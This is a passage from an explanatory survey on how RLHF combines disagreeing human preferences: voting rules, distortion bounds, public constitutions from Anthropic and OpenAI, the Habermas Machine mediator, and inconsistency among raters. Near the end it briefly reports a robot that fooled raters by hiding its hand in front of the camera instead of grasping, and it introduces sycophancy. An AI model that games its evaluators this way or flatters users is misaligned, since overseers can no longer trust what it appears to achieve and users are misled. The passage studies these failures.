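The repair requires deciding what counts as "close" and assumes that raters judge nearly identical answers in nearly identical ways. The 60–40 example breaks this assumption because every rater prefers B to C. If A gets half the weight and B and C share the other half, B still wins by 0.575 to 0.55, counting each answer's comparison with itself as a tie. Procaccia and colleagues used simulated raters and do not claim to know how common harmful duplicates are in real datasets, so the evidence of practical damage is much weaker than the mathematics.

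### How much raters disagree

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports 27,375 ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five answers to gender-related prompts on five-point scales for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness. Raters of the same answer differed about 85% of the time, counting differences of a single point. Men rated the same answers 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them 44% higher on emotional awareness than white participants did.

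The researchers then used DPO to train seven language models on different groups' ratings. The choice of group had small effects. Answers scored 0.035 lower on the study's measure of toxicity after training on women's ratings than after training on men's, and 0.049 higher on emotional awareness after training on liberals' ratings than after training on conservatives'.

The way the researchers handled disagreement had a larger effect. Compared with an untrained model, keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 0.242, taking the majority vote on each answer reduced it by 0.158, and using only the answers on which all raters agreed reduced it by 0.039. The difference between the first two is more than twice as large as the one between men's and women's ratings.

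Keeping every rating also leaves about three times as many ratings to learn from, but that probably doesn't explain the result, because averaging leaves one rating per answer, as majority voting does, and still reduced toxicity by 0.229. Majority voting probably did worse because it discards information about how strongly people felt. The experiment measured a fall in toxicity, though, as scored by another language model, GPT-4o-mini, and a model can become less toxic without representing its raters' different views any better.

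Forcing raters to pick a winner can also hide agreement. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) use the date of Malaysia's independence as an example. An answer could reasonably give 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaya, Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore formed Malaysia. They asked 20 Malaysians to judge three AI-written answers to each of 107 prompts. Three people saw each prompt, and they could accept as many answers as they liked. On 79% of the prompts, at least two answers had majority support, so any method that keeps one winner would have discarded an answer that most raters accepted.

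Participants accepted 65% of all the answers they saw. If they had accepted each answer at random with that probability, about 80% of prompts would have had several majority-supported answers, close to the 79% observed. The 79% therefore reflects that these raters accepted answers fairly readily, and is little evidence of whether they shared distinct cultural viewpoints. Their written reasons are better evidence. On a question about using Malay in a private company, all three raters accepted a pragmatic answer about corporate communication, and two of them also accepted one that explained the tension between national identity and business practice.

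The PRISM dataset covers far more of the world, with 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers from 75 countries. It asked them to describe in a few sentences how an AI model should behave. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) sorted these descriptions by the values they mentioned. It found that 49% of people asked for truthfulness, while most other values were each mentioned by fewer than a quarter. People who leave something out of a 40-word answer may still want it, so these percentages do not measure disagreement directly.

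Some people who wanted truthfulness meant claims with sources, some meant expert opinion, and some wanted the model to voice unpopular views. People made opposite requests about safety restrictions and about how human-like a model should seem. Many also distinguished between what a model should do by default and what it should do if asked, which a choice between two answers cannot record. Two human coders agreed only moderately on how to code the answers, so the coding involved a good deal of judgment.

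On many tasks, however, raters largely agree, so the choice of rule for combining their rankings hardly matters. If everyone ranks the answers in the same order, the Borda count and the Copeland rule give the same result. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that standard reward modelling has worked well on such tasks. For example, a new group of contractors liked InstructGPT's answers about as much as the original group did.

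The rule can matter even when agreement is high. InstructGPT's contractors typically split about 84 to 16. If 84% of raters put A first and 16% put it last, adding five successively worse paraphrases of B is enough to give B the higher Borda score, provided everyone prefers B to those paraphrases. A developer also cannot predict how people would divide on abortion from an average over thousands of requests to summarise an email or fix some code.

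### What comparisons leave out

The strength of preferences matters, as well as how they are counted. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) ask how much satisfaction a developer can lose by training on comparisons without knowing how much each person cares.

They assume that each answer gives each person a utility between 0 and 1, and that the aim is to maximize average utility. A person prefers $y$ to $z$ with probability $\sigma(\eta(u(y)-u(z)))$, where a larger $\eta$ means that people more reliably choose the answer with higher utility. A method's *distortion* is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method achieves. A distortion of 2 means that the method might achieve only half of the best possible average utility.

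Suppose that $\eta = 5$ and that 20% of people value answer A at 1 and every other answer at 0. The remaining 80% value A at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. People in the minority choose A over another answer 99% of the time. People in the majority prefer the other answer, but so weakly that they still choose A 38% of the time. Overall, the choices split almost exactly 50–50, so the data don't distinguish A from the other answers. Yet A's average utility is 0.2 and every other answer's is 0.08. A developer who picks at random among many such answers will probably get one with only two-fifths of A's average utility.

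If each person supplies one comparison, no method can escape this problem. Gölz and colleagues prove that with enough possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\eta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\eta}}{1-e^{-\eta}}$$

which is about 2.5 when $\eta = 5$ and grows roughly as $\eta/2$. Unlimited data do not help, because the missing information was never in the comparisons.

RLHF and DPO are equivalent in this analysis, and both do worse than that minimum. Without a limit on how far the policy can move from its reference, their distortion is at least about $\eta$ for large $\eta$. The upper bound is the square of the expression above, which is about 6.4 when $\eta = 5$. With such a limit, the distortion can grow exponentially with $\eta$, and for some ways of choosing which answers to compare, it has no upper bound.

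The exponential result comes from a mismatch between the answers that raters compare and the answers that the reference policy writes. Suppose most comparisons involve an answer C, which the reference policy almost never writes. Training then fits the reward model mainly to comparisons with C, and the model may misjudge A against B, which raters seldom compare. But the KL limit stops the policy from writing C often, so its output depends mostly on how the model scored A and B. Gölz and colleagues leave open whether RLHF can fail this badly when the compared answers come from the reference policy itself. InstructGPT's contractors ranked answers sampled from a version of the model, so the mismatch there was probably much smaller.

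These are worst-case results, proved by choosing the population that makes the outcome as bad as possible. They still point to a specific situation to watch for, in which a minority has a lot at stake and the majority barely cares.

### Repairs and their costs

One remedy is to ask each person for more than one comparison. With only one each, a population in which nobody has a preference looks the same as one split evenly between people with strong opposing preferences. Halpern and colleagues report that, under mild conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to identify the types of people in a population and how common each type is. The time a rater takes to choose can also indicate how strongly they feel.

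Ratings on a scale also help. In *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation*, Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues (2025) collected the answers of 39 Thai crowdworkers to 1,020 questions about social attitudes. With five-point answers, a trained model needed about 44% fewer people than simple averaging to estimate a population's views equally accurately, but it had almost no advantage with yes-or-no answers. However, people find it harder to give consistent scores than to compare two answers.

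A more radical option is to do without a single score. Nash learning from human feedback trains a policy to write answers that people will prefer to those of any rival policy:

$$\pi^{*}=\arg\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\,P(\pi\succ\pi')$$

Here $P(\pi\succ\pi')$ is the chance that a random person prefers an answer from $\pi$ to one from $\pi'$. The name refers to a Nash equilibrium, a state of a game in which neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. For a single prompt without a KL penalty, the solution is a voting rule called *maximal lotteries*, which can choose at random among several answers. In the 23-voter example, this rule picks Y with probability 7/11, X with probability 3/11 and Z with probability 1/11. No other choice, fixed or random, would be preferred to this mixture more than half the time.

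| Rule | 60–40 example with C | 60–40 example without C | 23 voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borda count (standard reward fitting) | B | A | Z |
| Copeland rule (majority labels) | A | A | Three-way tie |
| Maximal lotteries (Nash learning) | A | A | Y 64%, X 27%, Z 9% |

Nash learning achieves the lowest distortion that any method can guarantee from one comparison per person. The guarantee still holds when a KL limit keeps the policy close to the reference, provided the benchmark is the best policy under the same limit. But the developer has to find the equilibrium by training the policy against versions of itself, which is harder than maximising a fixed score. Near-copies of an answer can also affect maximal lotteries, although exact copies do not.

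Nash learning also does less for minorities than its mixing of answers suggests. It mixes answers only when no single answer wins a majority against every other. In the 60–40 example it always gives A, so the 40% who like A least never get an answer they prefer.

A developer who wants to serve that 40% can train separate reward models for different groups. The developer then has to decide which groups count, and each group's model has less data to learn from. People within a group may not agree much either. Ali and colleagues measured agreement on toxicity within each of their groups, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black participants, so a reward model trained only on conservatives' ratings would still average over a lot of disagreement.

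Shapira, Xiong and Singh, in *Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models*, describe a method that doesn't require naming groups. They learn a collection of reward functions such that, for any two answers, the share of functions that score one higher matches the share of raters who prefer it. The system can then show several answers side by side, or pick one of the resulting policies at random each time.

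Picking answers at random preserves the variety of views but can satisfy fewer people. If 60% of users prefer A and 40% prefer B, always giving A pleases 60% of them. Giving A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time pleases only 52%, because many users get the answer that others prefer.

A developer with a separate reward for each group could also maximise the reward of the worst-off group. This protects minorities whose preferences an average would override, but it lets a small group with extreme tastes determine everyone's answer. It also requires comparing satisfaction between groups, and the ratings provide no basis for doing so. Suppose group 1 scores A at 1 and B at 0, and group 2 scores A at 0 and B at 1. Giving A and B equally often is best for the worst-off group. Adding 10 to both of group 2's scores changes none of the predictions about its choices, but group 1 is now always the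 worst off, so the policy should always give A. The developer has to choose a common scale, and that choice may determine which answers the policy gives.

Methods of this kind also take extra computing. Shapira and colleagues note that they normally require retraining whenever someone changes how the groups' rewards combine. Their method breaks the problem into a series of easier ones that use only weighted averages. They have also worked on preparing a small set of policies that covers many possible rules for combining rewards, so that people can compare the results before choosing a rule.

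Personalisation fits the system to each user. Nobody can collect enough ratings to train a separate reward model for every person, so these methods describe each user as a mixture of a few shared tastes and estimate the mixture from a handful of choices. This works well for matters like length and tone, where one user's choice doesn't affect anyone else. Halpern and colleagues warn that personalisation could narrow what people read and reinforce what they already believe.

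Some requests affect other people too. If a man wants to track his ex-wife's phone, a model fitted to his preferences would help him, even though that could harm her. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale mention a proposal for "personalisation within bounds", in which users can adjust a model as long as they respect their community's rules. Somebody still has to set those bounds for people who disagree about them, which again requires combining preferences. All these methods also take people's views as they stand, whereas group deliberation gives people a chance to change them.

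### What raters are supposed to supply

Whether B or A should win in the 60–40 example depends on why the developer asked raters. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three possible reasons. Raters may be extending the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to consider. They may be providing evidence about a fact or about what their community thinks. Or they may have some authority to decide as representatives of the public.

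| What raters supply | Whom to choose | What to do with a 60–40 split |
|---|---|---|
| An extension of the designers' judgment | People who judge as the designers would | Usually treat it as noise; the designers can overrule either side |
| Evidence about a fact | People with relevant knowledge | Usually follow the majority |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample | Keep the percentages, since they are the finding |
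| Authority to decide | A random, representative group | Use a rule that people can defend as fair |

The case for following the majority on factual questions goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet in the 18th century. If each rater is right 60% of the time and they make their mistakes independently, the majority view among three raters is right about 65% of the time, and among 101 raters about 98% of the time. This argument doesn't apply to questions of taste, because they have no correct answer.

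When raters have authority, their votes count because of who they are, whether or not their judgments are right. Coyne compares such a group to a "mini-legislature". Legislatures usually start from majority rule, partly because those who lose one vote can win the next. That reason is weaker if the same minority loses on prompt after prompt, and the case for a compromise such as B is then stronger.

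InstructGPT mostly fits the extension account, because OpenAI's researchers screened contractors for agreement and answered their questions about hard cases. Under that account, a single reward model is a reasonable tool, and the 40 contractors don't need to represent humanity. Coyne places Anthropic's early RLHF work under the evidence account, because its researchers mostly let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and did not select them for agreement.

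Problems arise when developers use raters for incompatible purposes. Screening out people who disagree with the designers makes sense if raters are there to extend the designers' judgment, but it ruins a survey of public opinion and makes any claim of public authority for the result misleading. Coyne warns that a company could describe its raters as independent experts or representatives while keeping control of their judgments, and so appear to hand over responsibility that it still holds.

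Coyne's main recommendation is to split the rating task into separate questions and treat each according to its purpose. A developer might ask pharmacists whether a dosage is correct and follow the majority, ask a representative sample whether a joke is offensive and keep the full distribution, and let company staff decide whether an answer fits the house style. A rater asked only which of two answers is better has to guess which of these questions is meant. Raters will guess differently, and Coyne suspects this accounts for some of the disagreement developers treat as noise.

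## Group deliberation, mediators and written principles

When a rater picks one of two answers, the developer has to guess why. A developer can instead ask people what rules an AI system should follow. A group agrees on principles, or on a shared statement about a disputed question, and the developer uses the resulting text to guide training.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues for training models on a written constitution because the public can debate it more easily than the "opaque choices" of crowdworkers. People can read a constitution and object to specific rules, which they can't do with a reward model. Anthropic in 2023 and OpenAI in 2025 each asked about 1,000 people to help with such a document.

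### A constitution from 1,002 Americans

Anthropic already trained its Claude models with an AI judge that compared answers against principles the company had chosen. Its researchers worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, to replace those principles with ones from the public. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) describe the result in *Collective Constitutional AI* as the first language model fine-tuned on principles from a public process.

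Huang and colleagues recruited 1,002 US adults through a survey company and matched them to the population by age, gender, income and region, but not by race, which the company's tools did not cover. They also turned away people who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it with family or friends, because a pilot without this filter had data problems. In March 2023 only 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT, so the filter may have removed a large part of the public. They assumed it would not bias the sample too much.

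The participants used a modified version of Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own. They could not reply to one another. Each person had to cast at least 30 votes before adding a statement, which cut down on duplicates and nonsense. The researchers started with 21 statements they had written, seven of them based on Anthropic's existing principles, because pilot participants who saw no examples were often confused about what to propose.

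Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates and statements that were offensive, unintelligible or irrelevant, which left 275. One of the statements they ruled irrelevant was "The AI should report illegal activity", since a chatbot had no means of doing so. This was a sensible technical judgment in 2023, but an AI agent with an email account can report a crime, and removing the statement also excluded a contentious question.

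### Choosing principles that both camps accept

The researchers did not simply take the most popular statements. Polis sorts participants into opinion groups according to how they vote, and in this case it found two. Each statement $s$ then receives a *group-aware consensus* score, which multiplies the estimated shares of each group that agree with it:

$$\mathrm{GAC}(s)=\prod_{g\in G}P(\text{agree}\mid g,s)$$

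Suppose one group has 900 members and the other has 100. If 95% of the large group and 40% of the small group support a statement, it has almost 90% support overall but scores only 0.38. A statement with 88% support in both groups is slightly less popular overall but scores 0.77. The formula ignores the groups' sizes, so a small group that votes together can block a statement.

The researchers counted 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's constitution and went down the public's list until they had 95 as well, because they thought training was more likely to work on a document of similar length and density. This put the cut-off at 0.723, which nobody had chosen as a standard of consent. If Anthropic's document had been twice as long, the public one would have included less popular ideas.

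*Alignment as Jurisprudence* objects that this is still a kind of majority rule, because the chosen principles govern the model even when it is serving someone who rejects them. The scoring formula only partly addresses this, since it protects dissenters who vote as a bloc but not those scattered across both groups. A principle that 86% of each group supports passes with a score of 0.74, and it still applies when the model serves the other 14%.

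The formula also excludes the questions that divide people most, so the model has no guidance from the public when those questions come up. Huang and colleagues acknowledge a related gap. They added each principle to the constitution independently and left the model to resolve conflicts between them.

Participants generally agreed. The median statement scored 0.25 on a polarisation index that runs from 0 for a unanimous vote to 1 for an even split. Huang and colleagues take this as a sign that public participation could transcend partisan divides. The agreement may instead reflect how general many statements were, since few people will vote against respect or honesty. The researchers also note that people who share a principle may disagree about how to apply it.

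Finally, the researchers merged similar statements and reworded each one as an instruction to the AI judge. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". Merging gave each idea equal weight, regardless of how many people had submitted it or how much they cared about it. Anthropic (2023) published the finished constitution of 75 principles, with those that overlap with its own constitution in bold.

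Huang and colleagues found roughly 50% overlap in concepts between the two documents. Compared with Anthropic's version, the public's puts more emphasis on objectivity and impartiality, and on making answers easy to understand and accessible to people with disabilities. It also focuses more on what the model should do and less on what it should avoid. Some of the overlap may come from the seven starting statements based on Anthropic's principles, although the researchers doubt that so few statements out of 275 made much difference.

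### Did the public's principles change the model?

The researchers trained a "Public" model and a "Standard" model with the same pretraining, human feedback on helpfulness and random seeds. Only the constitution differed, so any systematic difference between the models should come from the principles.

| Test | Public model | Standard model |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
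| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, Elo score from human raters | 6 ± 9.1 | 8 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness, Elo score from human raters | 0 ± 8.9 | 22 ± 8.9 |
| Social bias (BBQ) | Lower in all nine categories | Higher in all nine categories |
| Match with Americans' political opinions (OpinionQA) | 2 to 3 points lower for every group | 2 to 3 points higher for every group |

The models were about equally capable and equally helpful. Raters found the Standard model slightly more harmless, a difference that was only just statistically significant. The gap was 22 Elo points, which means that raters would prefer the Standard model's answer about 53% of the time.

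The clearest gain was in social bias. BBQ tests whether a model falls back on stereotypes when the given information cannot settle a question, such as which of two people, one old and one young, was forgetful. The Public model did so less often than the Standard model in every category, and the gap was comparatively large for disability, which fits the public's emphasis on accessibility. But the Public model also declined to give an opinion more often, and a model that more readily says it cannot tell will look less biased on such questions. The test does not show whether the Public model relies less on stereotypes or is only more willing to say it cannot tell.

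The same reluctance probably explains the odd result that the model trained on the public's principles resembled the public less in its political opinions. The participants had asked for an impartial assistant, which will not answer an opinion survey the way its users would.

The Public model was more forthcoming on factual controversies. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained at length why scientists accept that the landing was real, while the Standard model refused to answer. When shown a principle found only in the public constitution, the Public model tended to agree with it, while the Standard model tended to disagree or deny having principles. Two of the researchers wrote these prompts to bring out differences, so the examples show that the models differ but not how often.

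None of these tests measures how closely the model follows its constitution, and Huang and colleagues say they had no other test that did. The training also gave some principles little chance to take effect. The AI judge applied the public's principles to answers to the same stock set of harmful prompts used for the Standard model. Prompts designed to provoke harmful answers are poorly suited to teaching a model, for example, to be accessible to disabled users. The researchers suggest that prompts tailored to the public's principles might have worked better.

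### OpenAI's survey on the Model Spec

OpenAI began with concrete answers instead of general principles. It wanted to know where the public disagreed with its Model Spec, the document on how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that the company recruited about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States. Participants had to read English but could explain their choices in their own language.

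Each participant reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on which people could reasonably disagree about the best answer. For each prompt, they saw four answers, three generated to represent different opinions and one from GPT-4o, OpenAI's main chatbot model when it was released in 2024. They ranked the answers, explained their ranking, scored criteria that OpenAI had written, and wrote their own.

Participants did not review the Model Spec itself. To compare their rankings with the Spec, OpenAI gave it to a reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, and had the model rank the same answers according to it. On average, participants agreed with this "Model Spec Ranker" about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreement was concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

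The 80% figure is less informative than it looks. OpenAI points out that its ranker had already learned from human preference data, which probably influenced how it interpreted the Spec. The ranker might therefore have agreed with the participants fairly often even without the Spec. Running the same model without the Spec would show how much of the agreement is due to it.

OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed amendments in two ways. In the first, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the disagreements, drafted changes to the Spec, and kept those that brought the ranker's rankings closer to the participants'. In the second, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a reasoning model checked whether the participants' written explanations supported them. The researcher noticed, for example, that participants would want the model to recognise indirect signs of suicidal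 intent, a point the automated method missed. The second method would not scale to a million participants, because a researcher could not read that many explanations.

OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally, adopting some, postponing others and setting others aside. *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a summary by the consultancy OwnYourAI (2025), gives the wording of one adopted change. The Spec had allowed "general persuasive political content" unless it exploited the characteristics of an individual or demographic group to manipulate them. The new wording allows political content for "an unspecified or broad audience" under the same condition, regardless of the topic, politician or party. This makes the rule clearer without changing it much.

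OpenAI did not adopt two more substantial requests. Many participants wanted the model to write more political content tailored to particular audiences, and many wanted it to write erotica for consenting adults. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a news report on the exercise, says OpenAI rejected the first because of the risk of large-scale individual targeting and deferred the second pending more research and product work. OwnYourAI adds that OpenAI considered the second request consistent with its earlier intentions.

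OpenAI has a serious argument for making the final decision on such requests itself. A participant who ranks four answers is judging a single conversation, where one tailored leaflet looks harmless. The ranking cannot reveal the danger, which comes from millions of leaflets. But the survey gave participants no chance to consider this argument, which might have changed their minds, and OpenAI acknowledges that it did not check its final proposals with them either.

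### The Habermas Machine

Neither exercise let participants discuss anything with one another. Huang and colleagues suggest that discussion could produce "a more reflective public voice", but discussion is slow, and confident speakers tend to dominate it. Researchers at Google DeepMind have tried using a language model as a mediator to help people with differing views find a statement they can accept.

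The first version appeared in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022). Participants wrote short opinions on questions such as whether to raise taxes on the rich, and a 70-billion-parameter language model drafted statements meant to win the whole group's approval. Participants preferred its drafts to the best opinion written by a group member more than 65% of the time. When the researchers secretly left some members' opinions out of the input, those members were more likely to disagree with the result. This is good evidence that the drafts drew on what people had written and were not just agreeable platitudes.

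Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) developed the idea further in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, published in *Science*. They named their system the Habermas Machine after Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher who argued that political decisions gain legitimacy from free discussion among equals. It works in rounds:

1. Each member of a small group privately writes an opinion on a question.
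2. A language model drafts many candidate group statements from these opinions.
3. A reward model predicts how each member would rank the candidates, using that member's own written opinion.
4. A voting rule called the Schulze method combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner.
5. Members read the winning statement and write criticisms of it.
6. The language model drafts revised statements from the opinions and criticisms, the system ranks them in the same way, and the members vote on the results.

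Unlike a standard reward model, this one makes a separate prediction for each person. The voting rule, the Schulze method, is also explicit. In the earlier example with 23 voters, it elects Y, as ranked pairs does. It is also less affected by near-duplicates than the Borda count, because adding a paraphrase that every voter ranks right next to the original cannot change whether some other statement wins.

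Across the experiments, with 5,734 people in total, participants rated the machine's statements as clearer, more informative and less biased than those of human mediators. In a direct comparison, they preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. Group members' views also moved closer together during the process, and the successful statements included dissenting views while respecting the majority. A virtual citizens' assembly with a sample chosen to represent the UK population produced similar results.

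The 56–44 preference for the Habermas Machine is modest, and the human mediators were ordinary participants assigned to write for their group, not professionals. A trained facilitator might do better, and would also do things the machine doesn't, such as keeping a discussion on topic or correcting a false claim. If every member of a group believes the same false statistic, the machine can produce a well-written consensus statement based on it.

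How much deliberation takes place is also debatable. Members write to the machine and read what it sends back, but they never question one another. This protects quieter members from louder ones. It also gives the machine considerable influence, because it selects which statements the group sees, and its developers trained it to write statements that people approve of. Greater agreement at the end could mean members understood one another better, or that they found the wording persuasive.

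The Habermas Machine produces a statement about a question such as tax policy and does not change the values of any AI system. A developer could ask a group how an assistant should handle a request for tailored propaganda, use the machine to produce a common statement, and train a model on it using Huang and colleagues' method. This would combine the two methods, but training would be a separate step with its own difficulties.

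### Who wrote the rules in force in 2026

The public constitution of 2023 was an experiment that Anthropic did not adopt in full for its products, but it did have some effect. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers choose and apply values, notes that Anthropic added a principle on respect for disability rights to Claude 3's constitution in 2024. Anthropic credited the addition to its work with the public.

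The current document is quite different. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists five Anthropic authors, "several Claude models" and many other contributors. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, counted fifteen outside reviewers in the acknowledgements and noted that the document is more than 35,000 tokens long. Anthropic was still presenting it as Claude's constitution in late November 2026.

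A short instruction that participants have voted on could be added directly to the list of principles used in 2023. With a long essay about character and judgment, the writers have to decide where the public's view belongs and how it affects the rest of the text, so they now have more influence over what a public contribution means.

Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* page describes a later study, from March 2026, in which nearly 81,000 Claude users talked about how they use AI, what they hope for and what they fear. About 80 times as many people took part as in 2023, but they did not vote on rules for the model.

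OpenAI's employees write the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that anyone at the company can propose changes, dozens of people have contributed text, and a broad set of internal stakeholders approves the final version. The company also credits many changes to public feedback. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), published six months before the collective alignment results, says the company had already run pilot studies with around 1,000 people. But the public has the least influence over the most important rules. OpenAI said in its 2025 report that it would be less likely to adopt changes to rules higher in the Spec's hierarchy, which include those that users cannot override.

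An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, points to two differences between these documents and a country's constitution. No democratic process shows that the governed have consented to them, and no independent body decides disputes about what they mean. If a user believes that Claude has violated its constitution, Anthropic, which wrote the text, also has the final say on how to interpret it.

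*Decentralising LLM Alignment* (2025) similarly criticises earlier efforts to involve more people in alignment for taking participants' input but giving them no power over the final model. The survey on the Model Spec fits this description well, as does the experiment with Polis, whose participants decided which principles went into the Public model but not whether anyone would use it.

The companies don't claim to have handed over control. Huang and colleagues say they avoid strong claims to speak for the American public, and OpenAI lists legitimacy among the limitations of its survey, partly because outsiders may find the automated steps hard to interpret. In *Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions* (Carlsmith, 2026), a lead author of Claude's constitution, speaking for himself, argues instead that publishing it lets people see which behaviour the company intends, criticise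 it, and choose a different AI if they dislike it.

This kind of choice helps users somewhat, especially if companies offer substantially different constitutions, but it does little for other people the system affects. For example, a voter who receives manipulative messages cannot protect herself by switching chatbots, because someone else chose the chatbot that wrote them.

Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, argue that public input should begin much earlier. In their view, affected people may have legitimate preferences about decisions throughout development, including what data to collect, what to optimise and whether to build the system at all. A vote on a chatbot's principles takes most of these decisions as given. Few people have views on neural network architectures, so Bachmann and colleagues suggest that advocacy groups or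 regulators could represent the public on technical questions. They offer a framework for analysing such decisions but have not tested it with real participants.

### Who counts as the public

A company that promised to obey the public would still need to decide whom to ask. Dai (2026) considers several possible answers in *Who is the public?*, an essay on a workshop held at Berkeley that August.

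AI users' conversations and posts are one source of evidence about what happens in real situations, and Dai has studied posts on a ChatGPT forum for this reason. But transcripts rarely show why someone asked a question or what they did with the answer. Researchers can learn more by recruiting people and asking them directly, though this makes the situation less natural. Recruitment also introduces its own bias. Dai notes that academic studies typically pay up to $10 an hour, below the minimum wage in 30 US states, and that the workshop's participants were unsure how this affects who signs up.

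The choice of participants can change the results. In polls presented at the workshop, AI experts and Claude users were generally positive about AI, while a representative sample of Americans was generally negative. Anthropic's 81,000 participants were all Claude users, so despite its large sample, the study could give too positive a picture of what the wider public wants. The filter in the 2023 experiment may have had a similar effect because it removed people with no familiarity with generative AI.

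Dai also discusses letting anyone report a problem without being invited. This would reach people whom surveys miss, though those who come forward will not be a representative sample. Dai's main proposal is to turn public feedback into evaluations, because evaluations can influence the people who make decisions about AI. The evaluations would give a company evidence about how its systems affect people, on matters the public had raised. The company could still write its own rules and decide whether to act on the evidence.

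### From a principle to behaviour

Even if a principle is legitimate, training may not preserve its meaning. Carlsmith explains that a constitution matters more as a guide for creating and grading training data than as a set of instructions the model reads. The text therefore affects the model's behaviour through thousands of examples and judgments, each of which could shift the principle's meaning.

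OpenAI says that its production models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec. Training may lag behind the latest version of the text, and sometimes it accidentally teaches the opposite of what the text requires. It also cannot cover every situation, and a model may give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, then behave differently in a new situation. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* applies to the company's general-access models, but some specialised models do not fully fit it.

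OpenAI published test scenarios in March 2026 to find such gaps. They cover as many of the Spec's requirements as possible, and OpenAI reports that newer models comply better. These tests check behaviour against the company's own reading of the Spec. Tests for the public's principles would need to reflect what participants meant by them. For the accessibility principle, for example, researchers could ask people with disabilities to use both the Public and the Standard model for their own tasks and report which served them better.

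## Where human judgment fails as a training signal

Training on human judgments can go wrong even when every rater agrees. Raters sometimes answer without having a view, and sometimes approve work that only looks good. Optimisation makes both problems worse because it searches for whatever scores highest, including outputs that score well only because of raters' mistakes.

### Answers without a settled opinion

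Raters who are required to choose will do so even when they have no preference. Survey researchers have known this since 1964, when Philip Converse found that people asked the same political questions months apart often gave almost unrelated answers. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same pattern in human ratings used in AI research. It used PRISM and PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people scored the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100.

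When the same person rated two nearly identical items, the scores differed by at least 15 points, the threshold for counting them as inconsistent, in 20% of the pairs found in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms. One PRISM participant rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. A PluriHarms participant gave 100 to a request for help with overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and 0 to much the same request worded in different technical language.

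Ghafouri and colleagues emphasise that the typical PRISM participant was inconsistent on 56% of their own pairs, compared with 20% of pairs overall. Both figures can be right only if the half of participants with the highest inconsistency rates supplied at most about a third of the pairs. The 20% is therefore a better guide to how often ratings conflict.

Random choices by raters do limited damage. If half of all raters choose at random and 90% of the rest prefer answer A to answer B, the recorded split is 70 to 30. The gap between the two answers' rewards shrinks from 2.2 to 0.85, but A still gets the higher reward. Systematic errors are more serious. People choose differently when they hear "90% survival" than when they hear "10% mortality", and a reward model fitted to such choices learns to reward the wording.

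The errors in PluriHarms seem to lean toward rating prompts as less harmful. The less consistent half of the raters scored prompts about 13 points lower on average, and removing the highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Part of this may come from the scale, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Dropping inconsistent raters could then mean dropping lenient ones. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that it is an open question whether this would produce a better reward model.

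Developers can improve their questions by repeating a small share of them, varying the wording and order, and letting raters say that they don't know. Someone who picks A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference, which is still worth learning from. These checks can miss opinions that are stable but wrong. They also miss a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" while others take it to mean "emotionally supportive", because that rater's answers are consistent. Finding such differences takes interviews or more specific questions.

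### Rewarding what looks good

*Learning from human preferences*, OpenAI's 2017 account of its experiments with human comparisons, describes a robot that was supposed to grasp objects. It learned instead to hold its hand in the camera's line of sight, which made it look as if it had picked the object up. Raters approved of what looked like a grasp, and the robot could produce that appearance more easily without grasping anything. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene as a visual cue.

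The fix was easy because the researchers could see what was wrong and knew what information the raters lacked. Written answers can look better than they are in many more ways. The best-studied of these is sycophancy, in which a model tells people what they want to hear.

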